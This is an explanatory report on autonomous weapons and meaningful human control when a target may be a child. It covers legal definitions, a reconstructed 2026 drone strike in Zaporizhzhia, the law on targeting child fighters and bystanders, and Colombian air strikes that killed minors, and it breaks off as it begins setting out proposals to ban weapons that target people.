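# Human control over autonomous weapons when the target may be a child

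## Autonomous weapons, human control and the children within their reach

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a person choosing the specific target. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. They range from landmines, which explode under whoever steps on them, to small drones whose camera and onboard computer can pick out a fuel tank or a truck. Governments have discussed them in Geneva for twelve years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. They have not agreed on how much control people must keep over such weapons, or on whether a new treaty should set the rules. Their latest review conference, which closed on 21 November 2026, handed the matter back to a group of experts for another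 two years, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

The dispute is sharpest when the person a weapon detects may be a child, meaning anyone under 18. A girl may be queuing for water beside a military truck, a boy may be cooking for an armed group, and a sixteen-year-old may be firing at a checkpoint. An attacker cannot treat these three alike. What an autonomous weapon would do in each case depends on how it works and when a person is involved.

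### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do, regardless of their appearance or how simple their software is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, sets out this definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. Its sensors measure features of its surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement, weight or a radio signal. It strikes when the readings match a target profile, a generalized pattern such as the outline, infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle.

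A profile describes a class of things, not the particular tank or person that will set the weapon off. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, along with the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles and some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until a target appears). A drone that relies heavily on AI but only navigates by itself falls outside the definition. The United States military uses almost the same wording in its policy, Directive 3000.09.

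The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), where state delegates draft the text in Geneva, uses a slightly longer definition. Its *Rolling text* (2025) characterizes these weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. An earlier version had only "select and engage", and the addition of "identify" became one of the most debated points of a session in September 2025, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks. The wording matters because each added verb is another condition a weapon must meet to fall under the definition, and a state could claim that a weapon that merely reacts to weight or heat does not identify anything.

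At the final session in September 2026, the chair also explained that whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it is capable of, regardless of the purpose for which it was designed, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A weapon still meets the definition if people specify only a category of target and the system determines which objects in that category to attack. The chair contrasted this with cases where the attackers themselves choose a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation.

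### One attack, from launch to impact

If the Ukrainian account is right, a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 involved all the steps. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), published in the New York Times, reconstructs the strike using information from Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* adds some details.

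The first step is activation. Russian operators launched a small fixed-wing drone, with about five others, towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. They had loaded its computer with terrain images and software that developers had trained to recognize certain kinds of object. After launch, they had no radio link to it and could do nothing more.

The drone sensed its surroundings with a video camera. On the way, the computer compared the camera's picture with the stored terrain images to stay on course. Near the petrol station, the software searched the picture for a target.

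The third step is the match. Investigators who read the code found that propane tanks were among the objects the software could recognize. The software most likely selected the tanks at the petrol station. The operators had sent the drone to a location but had not designated the tanks as a target.

The drone attacked at once, and nobody could confirm or cancel the attack. It missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people who were sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48 died.

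None of the three resembled a propane tank. An autonomous weapon can therefore endanger a person, including a child, in two ways. The person's own shape, heat or movement may match the target profile, or the person may be near something else that does. In the second case, better target recognition would not help.

The account comes from one side in the war. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed only that photographs of the debris showed its Jetson Orin minicomputer, a consumer product. The missing antenna rules out a pilot on a radio link, but a drone that flies to programmed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The best evidence that the drone chose its own target is therefore the code, and only Ukrainian officials and the specialists working with them have described it publicly. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled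 drone* (2026) relays the New York Times investigation and adds none of its own. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, told Kramer that this "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, and her conditional wording seems about right given the evidence.

### Where the person acts

The person piloting a drone remotely watches a video feed, decides that a particular vehicle or man is the target, and flies the drone into the target or releases a weapon. The pilot makes this decision shortly before the strike, about a single target they can see, even if the view is poor.

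Russian and Ukrainian forces also routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. The pilot finds and designates a target, and software then flies the drone for the final seconds, staying locked on even if jamming cuts the radio link. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous merely because it locks onto a pre-defined target, since a person has already chosen that target. But a pilot who has lost the link cannot break off the attack if a child runs into the road, so the drone is in practice beyond human control in those last seconds.

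A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets before an attack. A person formally approves each attack, and an ordinary bomb or missile may then carry it out. +972 Magazine and the Guardian described two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, as working this way. The Israel Defense Forces reject that description. They told the Guardian that they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes decision-support systems.

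In principle, the person who approves a proposed target has more room for judgement than anyone else described here, because no weapon is in the air yet. The approval's value as a safeguard depends on how carefully that person examines the proposal. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The user of an autonomous weapon, by contrast, acts at the start, when he or she can choose the area, the time, the target profile and how long the weapon stays active. Some systems also let the user watch and intervene, but the weapon at Zaporizhzhia did not.

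### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify human control over weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until a person acts. A human is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if no one intervenes after activation.

The phrases are useful, but they describe only where a person stands in the sequence, not what that person knows about the target or whether there is time to act on that knowledge.

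The supervisor of a ship's defensive gun is on the loop, but the gun may fire faster than he can react. This does little harm to civilians when the target is a missile over open sea. If a similarly fast weapon is used in a street, its supervisor is still on the loop but may be unable to prevent the death of a passer-by. The ICRC warns that where a weapon's speed prevents human intervention and a slower weapon would spare civilians, the attacker may be obliged to use the slower one.

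A human in the loop also does not guarantee restraint. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report from the November 2026 conference, mentions Ukrainian civilians who describe drones "hunting" them as they shop or go to school. People were piloting those drones, so if the civilians' accounts are accurate, the pilots had control and used it to pursue civilians.

The phrase "out of the loop" misleads by understating human involvement. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. Yet people selected the petrol station, trained the software and launched the drone towards a city. The ICRC insists that someone always decides to launch and remains accountable for whether the attack is lawful.

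Negotiators now use phrases that describe the quality of control. "Meaningful human control" means that people must have enough knowledge of each use of force, enough influence over it and enough time to make the legal and moral judgement themselves. The Geneva draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows the form and timing of control to vary with the weapon and the setting.

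### The three rules of attack

Whatever the weapon, the people who plan and carry out an attack have to follow three rules.

Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A weapon set to strike such trucks carries a high risk of hitting a similar truck in which civilians are fleeing. A weapon set to strike tanks is safer, because a tank is always a military object.

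The rule of proportionality prohibits attacking even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, if a single supply truck stops beside a full school bus, the truck is still a military objective, but destroying it there would almost certainly be unlawful.

Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm. They include checking the target, choosing the weapon and timing carefully, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts change. If two drones can do the same job but only one lets its operator abort when children appear, the duty to take precautions may require the attacker to use that one.

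A pilot can apply all three with the target on the screen, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to apply them at activation, before anyone knows what will trigger a strike. In the ICRC's view, the user must be satisfied that any strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and duration.

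It also acknowledges disagreement about whether an attack with such a weapon begins when a person activates it or when something triggers it. The ICRC takes the first view. A state that took the second could try to present the machine's own last-moment checks as part of its precautions, though the ICRC denies that technical features alone can fulfil the duty to take precautions.

### Three situations of children

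Applied to children, the rules lead to different results, depending on what the child is doing.

The first child, the girl in the water queue, is a civilian bystander, so nobody may target her. If the truck beside her is a lawful target, the attacker must count her in the expected civilian harm and look for a way to spare her. An autonomous weapon can harm her without misidentifying her, because software that looks for trucks may not detect people at all.

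The second is a child who is associated with an armed group but is not fighting. "Associated" covers any role in an armed force or group, so it includes a boy who cooks, carries loads or washes clothes. He may wear the group's uniform, sleep in its camp and ride in its vehicles, so he could look just like a fighter in sensor data. He differs from a fighter in his role and conduct, but whether that protects him from attack is legally contested.

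The third child is fighting. The ICRC states, without an exception for age, that civilians lose their protection against attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Fighters who surrender or are left defenceless by wounds may not be attacked, whatever they did before. Lawyers again disagree about how far a child's age should alter the use of force against a child who is shooting.

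The same boy can pass through all three situations in a day, carrying water in the morning, taking up a rifle at noon and lying wounded by evening. A weapon whose user set the target profile in advance could misclassify him after each change.

### How many children, and by what weapons

The UN Secretary-General's latest annual report on violations against children in war, *Children and armed conflict* (2026), appeared on 16 June 2026 and covers 2025. UN monitors verified that parties to conflict killed 6,266 children, 34 per cent more than the year before, and maimed 7,958, an increase of 10 per cent. Armed forces and groups recruited or used 6,607 children. Altogether, the monitors verified grave violations against 24,174 children, the most since this monitoring began.

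The true numbers are higher because monitors cannot reach many of these places. In the Gaza Strip alone, the UN had yet to verify reports that another 4,588 children had been killed.

For some countries the figures also give an idea of how common the second and third situations are:

| Country | Children recruited or used, verified in 2025 | In combat roles |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan (Taliban) | 204 | 62 |
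| Central African Republic | 234 | 65 |
| Colombia | 371 | 57 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1,397 | 421 |
| Haiti | 892 | 378 |

In the first four countries fewer than a third of these children had a recorded combat role, and in Haiti 42 per cent did. The others may not all have had support roles, such as cooking or carrying supplies. The UN counted the other 142 boys in Afghanistan in support roles, but it gives no breakdown of the rest for Congo, and monitors may not always have known what a child did. Even so, a target profile that relied on a child being with an armed group, wearing its clothes or riding in its trucks, would include many children with no recorded combat role.

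In paragraph 9, the Secretary-General writes that the wider use of drones and the growing integration of AI into targeting have strained the special protections for children and "contributed to a sharp increase in the scale of harm to children". He says these capabilities have made strikes faster, longer in range and more frequent in densely populated areas, and that forces in several places carried out drone-enabled and remotely operated attacks "with limited human oversight". He adds that reports of AI-supported target selection underline concerns about reduced human control and about errors from incomplete or unreliable data.

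This is a serious charge from a body with monitors on the ground, but its scope is limited. Paragraph 9 gives no figure for the children harmed through AI-supported targeting and names no system or incident. Software that supports target selection is decision support in the terms used above, and the remark about limited oversight concerns remotely operated attacks. Neither is an autonomous weapon, so the worry about human control extends well beyond weapons that select their own targets.

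The totals do not isolate harm by autonomous weapons either. The UN sorts casualties by the means that caused them, such as air strikes, shelling, gunfire or explosive ordnance. These statistics do not show whether a pilot, an analyst with a ranked list or software selected the target of an air strike. The UN attributes 24 child casualties in Haiti to drone strikes and names state actors and private military and security companies as users of drones there, but it does not say how those drones found their targets. In Afghanistan, explosive ordnance accounted for 271 of 390 child casualties, but that category combines mines, the oldest autonomous weapons, with improvised bombs and leftover munitions. Some of those children may well have been victims of mines, but the UN's figures do not show how many.

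### What is known about use in 2025 and 2026

Autonomous weapons in the ICRC's broad sense are in service. Apart from mines, these weapons have typically targeted missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always with an operator who can step in. The ICRC sees militaries moving away from these practices as they develop swarms, use AI in targeting and widen the range of targets.

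It is unclear how much control humans keep over drones that pick targets on a battlefield where people live. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use the technology. This is last-mile autonomy, in which the drone guides itself over the final stretch to a target a human has chosen. Kramer reports that Ukraine has also tested systems that select their own targets. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), citing a New Scientist article, reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The journal adds "if true", and the test was a one-off. *Украински AI*, a Bulgarian news report on the same claim, states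 that Ukraine's current rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage.

Press accounts disagree about whether weapons that operate without human control are already in use. NPR reported on 16 November that the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza were still under remote human control. Ten weeks earlier, an AFP dispatch in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), reported that countries were already using weapons capable of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. Definitions explain part of the difference, since a ship's defensive gun would be enough to make the AFP statement true. But the NPR statement conflicts with the Ukrainian account that the drone in Zaporizhzhia selected its own target.

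Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a drone selected its own target. As the Hindustan Times points out, a drone with last-mile guidance and one that selects its own target can share an airframe, a camera and a computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final choice. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine the software because the Russians had left the module unencrypted. If it had been encrypted, they would have had little evidence except a broken airframe and a minicomputer that anyone can buy from about $249.

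## What the law of war requires when a target may be a child

The law on attacking children is the same whether a pilot or a computer picks the target. Treaties set minimum ages for recruitment and govern the treatment of captured children, but none contains a rule on whether soldiers may shoot a child who is shooting at them. Lawyers have to work that out from general rules that don't mention age, and they disagree about the result.

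### Fifteen and eighteen

The ages come from five instruments:

| Instrument | Age line | Main rule for children below it |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), Article 77 | 15 | In wars between states, governments may not recruit them and must take all feasible measures to keep them out of the fighting |
| Additional Protocol II (1977), Article 4 | 15 | In civil wars, neither side may recruit them or let them take part |
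| Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), Article 38 | 15 | The same limits as Protocol I, although the Convention otherwise defines a child as anyone under 18 |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998), Article 8 | 15 | Recruiting them or using them in hostilities is a war crime |
| Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child (2000) | 18 | States may not conscript them and must keep young volunteers out of combat; armed groups should not recruit them at all |

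A state that accepts a sixteen-year-old as a volunteer and keeps him away from combat breaks none of these rules. An armed group that recruits him breaches the Optional Protocol, but its commander does not commit the war crime.

All these duties fall on the side that recruits the child. Article 77 also has three paragraphs on children captured by an enemy. René Provost, a law professor at McGill University, points out in an essay republished by the Royal Society of Canada that the article skips the phase between recruitment and capture, when the child is fighting. Birhane, in *Targeting of Children in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, finds the same gap in the rules for civil wars. Neither lawyer concludes that the gap makes a child fighter immune from attack.

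### Fighting, helping and resting

In a war between states, members of the armed forces are combatants. The enemy may attack them at any time, even when they are asleep, until they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The definition of a combatant has no minimum age, so a child enrolled in an army is also a combatant.

Everyone else is a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, a phrase that appears in both Additional Protocols. Since no treaty defines direct participation, many lawyers start from the Interpretive Guidance that the Red Cross published in 2009. It proposes three tests, and an act has to meet all of them:

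1. The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or things.
2. The act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
3. The person means the act to help one side in the conflict at the expense of the other.

A boy who fires at a patrol meets all three, but one who cooks for the gunmen fails the second, because feeding them supports the fighting without directly harming anyone. Other roles are harder to classify. Human Rights Watch's *I Thought I’d Never See My Mom Again* (2026), a report on recruitment in Colombia, describes children who gather intelligence and handle drones. A girl who phones gunmen to tell them where a patrol is so that they can ambush it is probably part of the attack, but one who phones to tell them which strangers came to the village this week probably is not.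 An observer watching from the air could not tell the two apart, because both are girls using a phone.

Under the Red Cross's Guidance, a civilian who stops participating in hostilities regains protection at once. Critics call this the "revolving door", because it lets a person farm by day and fight by night. The Guidance limits this protection in civil wars, where the law has no combatant status for rebels. It treats anyone whose lasting role in an armed group is to fight as having a "continuous combat function", and government forces may attack such a person at any time. Experts still dispute this category. Some would let soldiers attack every member of the group, even a cook, while others would let them attack only those who are fighting at that moment. Whether a boy asleep in a rebel camp is a lawful target depends on which view is right, and none of these views depends on his age.

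The Red Cross's commentary on the Guidance states that children too young for lawful recruitment may lose their protection against direct attack. Under the 2015 US Law of War Manual, too, direct participation does not depend on age. Provost adds that the International Criminal Court and the Special Court for Sierra Leone found that children can take a direct part in hostilities, and that both courts read participation broadly. He infers that such children may be targeted. But these were trials of people who had recruited children, where a broad reading works in the children's favour. If attackers adopted the same reading, more children would be exposed to fire.

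### Doubt about who someone is

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether that person is one.

Provost builds on this rule. He argues that the fact that a possible target is a child should itself raise a doubt, and that an attacker should need clearer evidence than for an adult before firing. The presumption would also make it easier for a child to count as having left the fight. An adult in uniform who runs from a battle might only be regrouping, so the enemy may lawfully keep shooting at him. Provost would treat a child who does the same as having withdrawn.

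This is a modest and sensible use of the rule, but it has two weak points. Article 50(1) belongs to the protocol on wars between states, and Protocol II, which covers civil wars, has no equivalent. Provost's own examples come from civil wars in Uganda and Colombia, so he needs the presumption to bind there as customary law. The presumption also helps only a child whom the attacker recognizes as one, so it doesn't protect a tall sixteen-year-old whom the attacker takes for an adult.

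American forces have sometimes treated a person's age as evidence that he is a fighter. Their label "military-age male" has no fixed minimum age. *Collateral kids*, a 2024 article by Provost and Wijenayake, reports that some users of the term start at 16, while one informant put the age at around 12 in Afghanistan. It also cites a 2012 New York Times report that the Obama administration counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant. But under the 2023 revision of the US manual, being a male of military age does not make someone a target without further information.

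### Two views of the child who fights

The stricter reading of the law treats child fighters exactly like adult ones. Pack (2016) reached that conclusion after surveying international law in *Targeting Child Soldiers*. The rules on combatants and on direct participation in hostilities have no exception for age, and a bullet fired by a 14-year-old is as dangerous as any other. Provost mentions that the first American soldier to die in Afghanistan was reportedly a sergeant shot by a 14-year-old boy.

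He also describes a squad from the Royal Irish Regiment that met the West Side Boys, a group made up mostly of armed children, in Sierra Leone. The soldiers hesitated to open fire, and the group took them prisoner. Two weeks later British special forces attacked with helicopter support, and between 25 and 150 of the West Side Boys died. The soldiers' restraint at the first meeting did not save the children, though one episode cannot settle a legal question.

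The same reading can justify much more than shooting back. In Sri Lanka, government aircraft bombed what the government called a training camp of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army that used child soldiers. The bombs reportedly killed 61 minors, most of them girls. The facts were in dispute, but even by the government's account, the dead were trainees who were far from any battle. The government insisted that it could target and kill any child who took up arms.

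Pack proposes changing the law so that soldiers may attack fighters under 12 only in self-defence. That would protect the youngest fighters, but soldiers would have to judge age through a gunsight, which is hard because an eleven-year-old and a thirteen-year-old can easily look the same age.

Frédéric Mégret went further in a short 2013 piece that both Pack and Provost discuss. He suggested treating children in armed forces as non-combatant members, whom the enemy may attack only while they are directly participating. A child asleep in camp would not be a target, but one who picked up a rifle would be. Pack calls the reform problematic. Provost objects that it assumes children can never be full fighters, when some fight as ruthlessly as adults and do so all the time. Mégret's rule would also oblige soldiers to leave a known enemy alone until he is dangerous again. That is a real burden, though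 the Red Cross already asks soldiers to accept it with any civilian who fights only now and then.

Provost himself thinks soldiers may target a child fighter but must use the least harmful means that works. He starts from Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering. If two methods bring the same military advantage, he argues, an attacker must choose the one that causes less suffering, so soldiers should wound rather than kill and capture rather than wound where they can. The French text supports him slightly, because its phrase *maux superflus* can mean needless evils as well as needless injuries, and killing a child whom soldiers could have captured is surely a needless evil.

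He applies the rule to two cases. In Uganda, a child firing an AK-47 runs at government troops, and the troops may shoot to kill because nothing else will stop the attack in time. In Colombia, a drone spots a boy in rebel uniform napping against a tree with his gun beside him. The attacker would have to show what military advantage killing the boy would bring and that there is no less harmful way to gain it. On the usual view, the attacker could lawfully target an adult in the same uniform without showing either.

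Provost admits that scholars such as Yoram Dinstein reject case-by-case balancing under Article 35, and that lawyers have long argued over whether any duty to capture exists in war. He replies that such a duty "ought to" apply to children even if it applies to nobody else, which makes his rule partly a proposal for what the law should become. Birhane similarly argues that forces in civil wars may target children who fight, but should apply the tests of direct participation and combat function to them differently. State practice offers some support, since Canada's 2001 manual keeps even under-15s who take part in hostilities under protection.

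Pack has the better case under current law. The legal texts contain no exception for age, the Red Cross accepts that a child fighter can be a lawful target, and Provost concedes it. The argument for restraint is strongest when the child is no immediate threat, as with the napping boy. Requiring restraint would also affect the choice of weapon, because a drone that can only explode cannot take a prisoner.

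### Children near the target

A child who is merely standing nearby raises another question: how much her death should count when an attacker judges whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Provost and Wijenayake argue that it must count for more than an adult's. Their argument has six steps:

1. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits excessive civilian harm but gives no scale for measuring it.
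2. Attackers therefore have to assign weights themselves, and armed forces already do this for military targets and civilian objects.
3. Other rules of war place some civilian objects and some civilians above the rest, and children are among those with extra protection.
4. The proportionality rule belongs to the same body of law, so attackers should read it in line with those other rules.
5. In practice, many armed forces already treat the death of a child as worse than that of an adult.
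6. So attackers who know, or could reasonably know, that some of the civilians are children must give harm to them greater weight.

The third step has good support. A trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the symbolic value of the Old Bridge of Mostar when judging whether an attack was proportionate. For people, the Fourth Geneva Convention provides for hospital and safety zones that can shelter children under 15, and for agreements to evacuate children from besieged areas.

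The fifth step is weaker. The two authors interviewed only ten people, all current or former members of the Canadian, Dutch, Indian, Israeli or Sri Lankan military. An Israeli military lawyer told them that his side had a basic rule against killing children in targeted killings, though the authors add that the war in Gaza since October 2023 has changed what Israel accepts. Most of the people they approached in the American, British, French and Australian forces were reluctant to discuss the subject. Military manuals do not address the point. And if a commander spares children because their deaths would enrage the local population, that is not evidence that he thinks the law requires it.

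Most experts start from the premise that all civilian lives have equal weight. Some fear that if a kindergarten counts for more than a prison, someone will eventually decide that certain civilians hardly count. Those who favor giving children extra weight reply that it makes some otherwise lawful strikes unlawful and makes no strike on adults easier to justify.

That reply works for a single strike, which an attacker either carries out or abandons. It works less well when the attacker must choose between targets. Suppose a commander can bomb either of two bridges of equal military value, with three children near the first and four adults near the second. If a child's life counts for enough more than an adult's, he should bomb the second bridge, and the adults there die because of the weighting.

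A related objection is that the rule discriminates against adults, especially men. The paper's answer is that the Geneva Conventions prohibit only adverse distinctions. The First Convention, for example, bars worse treatment of the wounded on grounds of sex but requires special consideration for women. This reading of treaty law seems right, but it does not help the four adults at the bridge.

A practical objection is that soldiers often cannot tell how old people are. An Indian officer said it is impossible to look out for children "when bullets are flying around". The proposed rule accepts this for close combat and applies only when the attacker can find out a target's age. It would most obviously apply to deliberate strikes, where the attacker has hours of drone footage. But even then the test is crude. A retired Israeli military lawyer said her colleagues asked whether a person looked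 like a child, so an eleven-year-old would pass as a non-combatant and a seventeen-year-old would look like an adult. In practice, the extra weight would go mainly to small children.

A rule that gives children extra weight in judging proportionality would also not specify how much. In the authors' main example, a rebel leader is in an isolated house and infrared images show eight people inside. If six of them turn out to be children at a birthday party, the strike needs a greater military advantage to be lawful, but the authors cannot tell the commander how much greater. Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli military, complained that he did not know whether to tell soldiers that a child equals one adult or five. A human commander can leave the ratio vague, but anyone who writes software to calculate proportionality has to choose one, and the authors warn that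 such software makes the choice harder to see.

That conclusion is a reasonable reading of the treaties, but states have not adopted it as a rule. The duty to take precautions is better established. If an attacker can learn that a school lets out at noon, the attacker should strike at another hour, however much weight harm to a child is given in judging proportionality.

### Colombia's air strikes in 2025

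In Colombia, strikes ordered by people have hit targets with children inside. In 2019, under President Iván Duque, a strike on a rebel camp in Caquetá killed eight children. The defence minister resigned after it emerged that the government had concealed the deaths, and Semana, a Colombian magazine, reported on an intelligence document showing that the military had known minors were there. Gustavo Petro, then in opposition, spoke of war crimes. As president, he suspended such strikes in 2022. He resumed them in 2024 on the condition that they caused no casualties among recruited minors, according to Reuters' *Deaths of child recruits will not halt bombing of illegal armed groups* (2025).

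Four Colombian army operations killed 15 minors, eight boys and seven girls, between August and November 2025, according to medical examiner's findings cited in Colombia Reports' *Colombia's army killed 15 minors in air strikes since August* (2025). Three died in Guaviare on 24 August, and four in early October. A strike in Guaviare on 10 November killed seven, and another in Arauca killed a teenage girl at about the same time.

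The deadliest strike, on 10 November, killed 19 people, including the seven minors. It hit a column of the EMC, a faction of former FARC guerrillas led by a commander known as Iván Mordisco. Petro, who ordered the strike, said he had not known there were minors in the column. According to Sur's *La muerte de niños en el conflicto armado interno*, a Colombian commentary, 20 soldiers were at imminent risk of attack from a force of perhaps 100. The commentary notes that the military's operational log was not public, so outsiders could not check what the intelligence had shown.

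Even if Petro is right about what he knew, he and his commanders had reason to suspect that minors were present. The 2024 condition would have been pointless unless the government expected to find children in rebel ranks. Three children had died in the same province in August, although the forensic institute announced this only a week after the November strike. The law requires the military to do everything feasible to verify a target, so the important question is what more it could have found out before the strike. Military prosecutors opened an inquiry into whether the strike had complied with international law.

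Defence Minister Pedro Sánchez defended the strikes by saying, "Whoever gets involved in hostilities loses protection, without distinction" (Arab News, *Colombian officials say 7 children were killed in an airstrike*, 2025). His statement matches Pack's reading on age, but it goes too far if applied to everyone in the column, because a child who only carries supplies or cooks is involved with the group without taking a direct part in hostilities.

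Petro conceded that minors "fall" in such strikes "as combatants", as Sur's *Principios humanitarios y necesidad militar* reports, but argued that the target was the armed column, never the minors as such. Iris Marín, the national human rights ombudswoman, said that armed groups had recruited the seven by force and were using them as human shields. The difference matters legally because a minor's death counts under the proportionality rule only if the minor was a civilian. The public accounts do not establish what each of the seven did in the column, and most of the recruited children whom UN monitors counted in Colombia that year had no recorded combat role.

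The rescue of the 20 soldiers is the government's best argument. If the column was moving into position for an ambush, the case is closer to Provost's example of the running child than to his example of the napping one. Provost would still ask whether the soldiers could have withdrawn or called for reinforcements. *Los bombardeos y menores* (2024), by Indepaz, a peace research institute in Bogotá, argues that the duty of precaution rules out any bombing that puts under-18s at risk, even when they count as combatants. This goes beyond the treaty, whose duty of precaution protects civilians.

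### Does sparing children reward their recruiters?

Petro also defended the strikes by writing that if they stopped, "mafia bosses will recruit more children" because they would see that children kept them safe from attack. AP's *Human rights office calls on Colombia to suspend airstrikes* reported the remark after Marín had asked him to suspend strikes on groups that might include minors.

The objection is plausible, and Colombia's suspension of bombing is a rough test of it. Human Rights Watch compared seven sets of data and found that reported recruitment rose sharply from early 2023, some months after the bombing stopped, and stayed high through 2024. The timing fits Petro's theory, but the organisation attributes the rise mainly to EMC groups in one province, Cauca, and describes other reasons for taking children, who serve as lookouts, informants and couriers in territory that rival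 groups are fighting over. Recruitment also continued after the bombing resumed. The ombudsman's office counted 428 cases in 2025, according to CTV News' *Four minors killed in Colombia’s guerrilla crackdown*.

Neither Petro's figures nor those of Human Rights Watch show that sparing children leads armed groups to recruit more of them. Petro also weakened his own case by claiming that child recruitment had fallen by 34 per cent during his time in office. If that is true, nearly two years without bombing did not produce the surge he predicted. Human Rights Watch says recruitment rose, but if it did, the suspension of bombing is one of several possible causes.

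The objection is also stronger against some forms of restraint than others. A promise never to bomb a group that has children in it gives the group an obvious reason to keep children in its ranks. Provost's rule gives it much less reason to do so, because soldiers could still shoot a child who attacks them and bomb when no milder measure would work. The law also does not usually withdraw protection because an enemy exploits it. Armed groups gain from hiding among civilians, for example, but Additional Protocol I still requires attackers to protect those civilians.

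### What the Secretary-General asked for

In his June 2026 report, the Secretary-General called on Colombia's government to refrain from military operations "in areas where children are present". The United Nations had attributed the killing or maiming of 24 children in 2025 to the Colombian armed forces. He also called on the armed groups to stop recruiting and using children.

His request goes well beyond what the treaties require. It covers ground operations as well as bombing, and children are present almost everywhere people live, so a government that followed it literally could hardly fight at all. The UN human rights office in Colombia had asked for less in November 2025, when it urged the precautions that the law already requires to prevent the deaths of children.

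Minors continued to die in military operations. By mid-2026 the director of the forensic institute put the total for Petro's four-year term at about 65, all aged 14 to 17, according to La Opinión's *Al menos 65 niños murieron en bombardeos durante este gobierno*. Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August and stepped up the campaign. Radio Santa Fe's *Medicina Legal identificó tres menores entre muertos en bombardeo a disidencias* (2026) reported that three of the first nine bodies examiners identified from a 27 August operation in Guaviare were those of minors. Four days later another strike in the province killed 24 people, two of them minors, according to Vanguardia's *Medicina Legal confirma muerte de dos menores más en bombardeo* (2026).

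### What an attacker would have to find out

If Pack and Sánchez are right, an attacker needs to determine whether an armed person is a combatant, has a lasting combat role or is taking a direct part in hostilities, but hardly needs to consider the person's age. If Provost and Wijenayake are right, age would still matter for bystanders, but only where the attacker could reasonably discover it.

If Provost is right about child fighters, an attacker must also estimate the age of every person targeted. The attacker would use that estimate to decide how much evidence is needed, whether to try capture first and how soon to accept that the person has left the fight. It would have to be most accurate for teenagers, who are easiest to mistake for adults and who made up all of the roughly 65 dead in Colombia. The user of an autonomous weapon would need to know before launch whether a sensor could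 make such an estimate.

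## The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people

Anyone who launches an autonomous weapon at people has to judge beforehand whether everyone it might strike will be a lawful target. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch doubt that anyone can make that judgement reliably, and both want a treaty that bans such weapons. Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 civil society organisations that Human Rights Watch co-founded, are also campaigning for a treaty.

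### What each organisation would prohibit

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the Geneva draft in August, shortly before the experts' final session. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way, which seems to include a drone that homes in on someone's phone. The ban would apply to weapons "designed or used" this way, so an army could not build a drone to target vehicles and then set it to target people.

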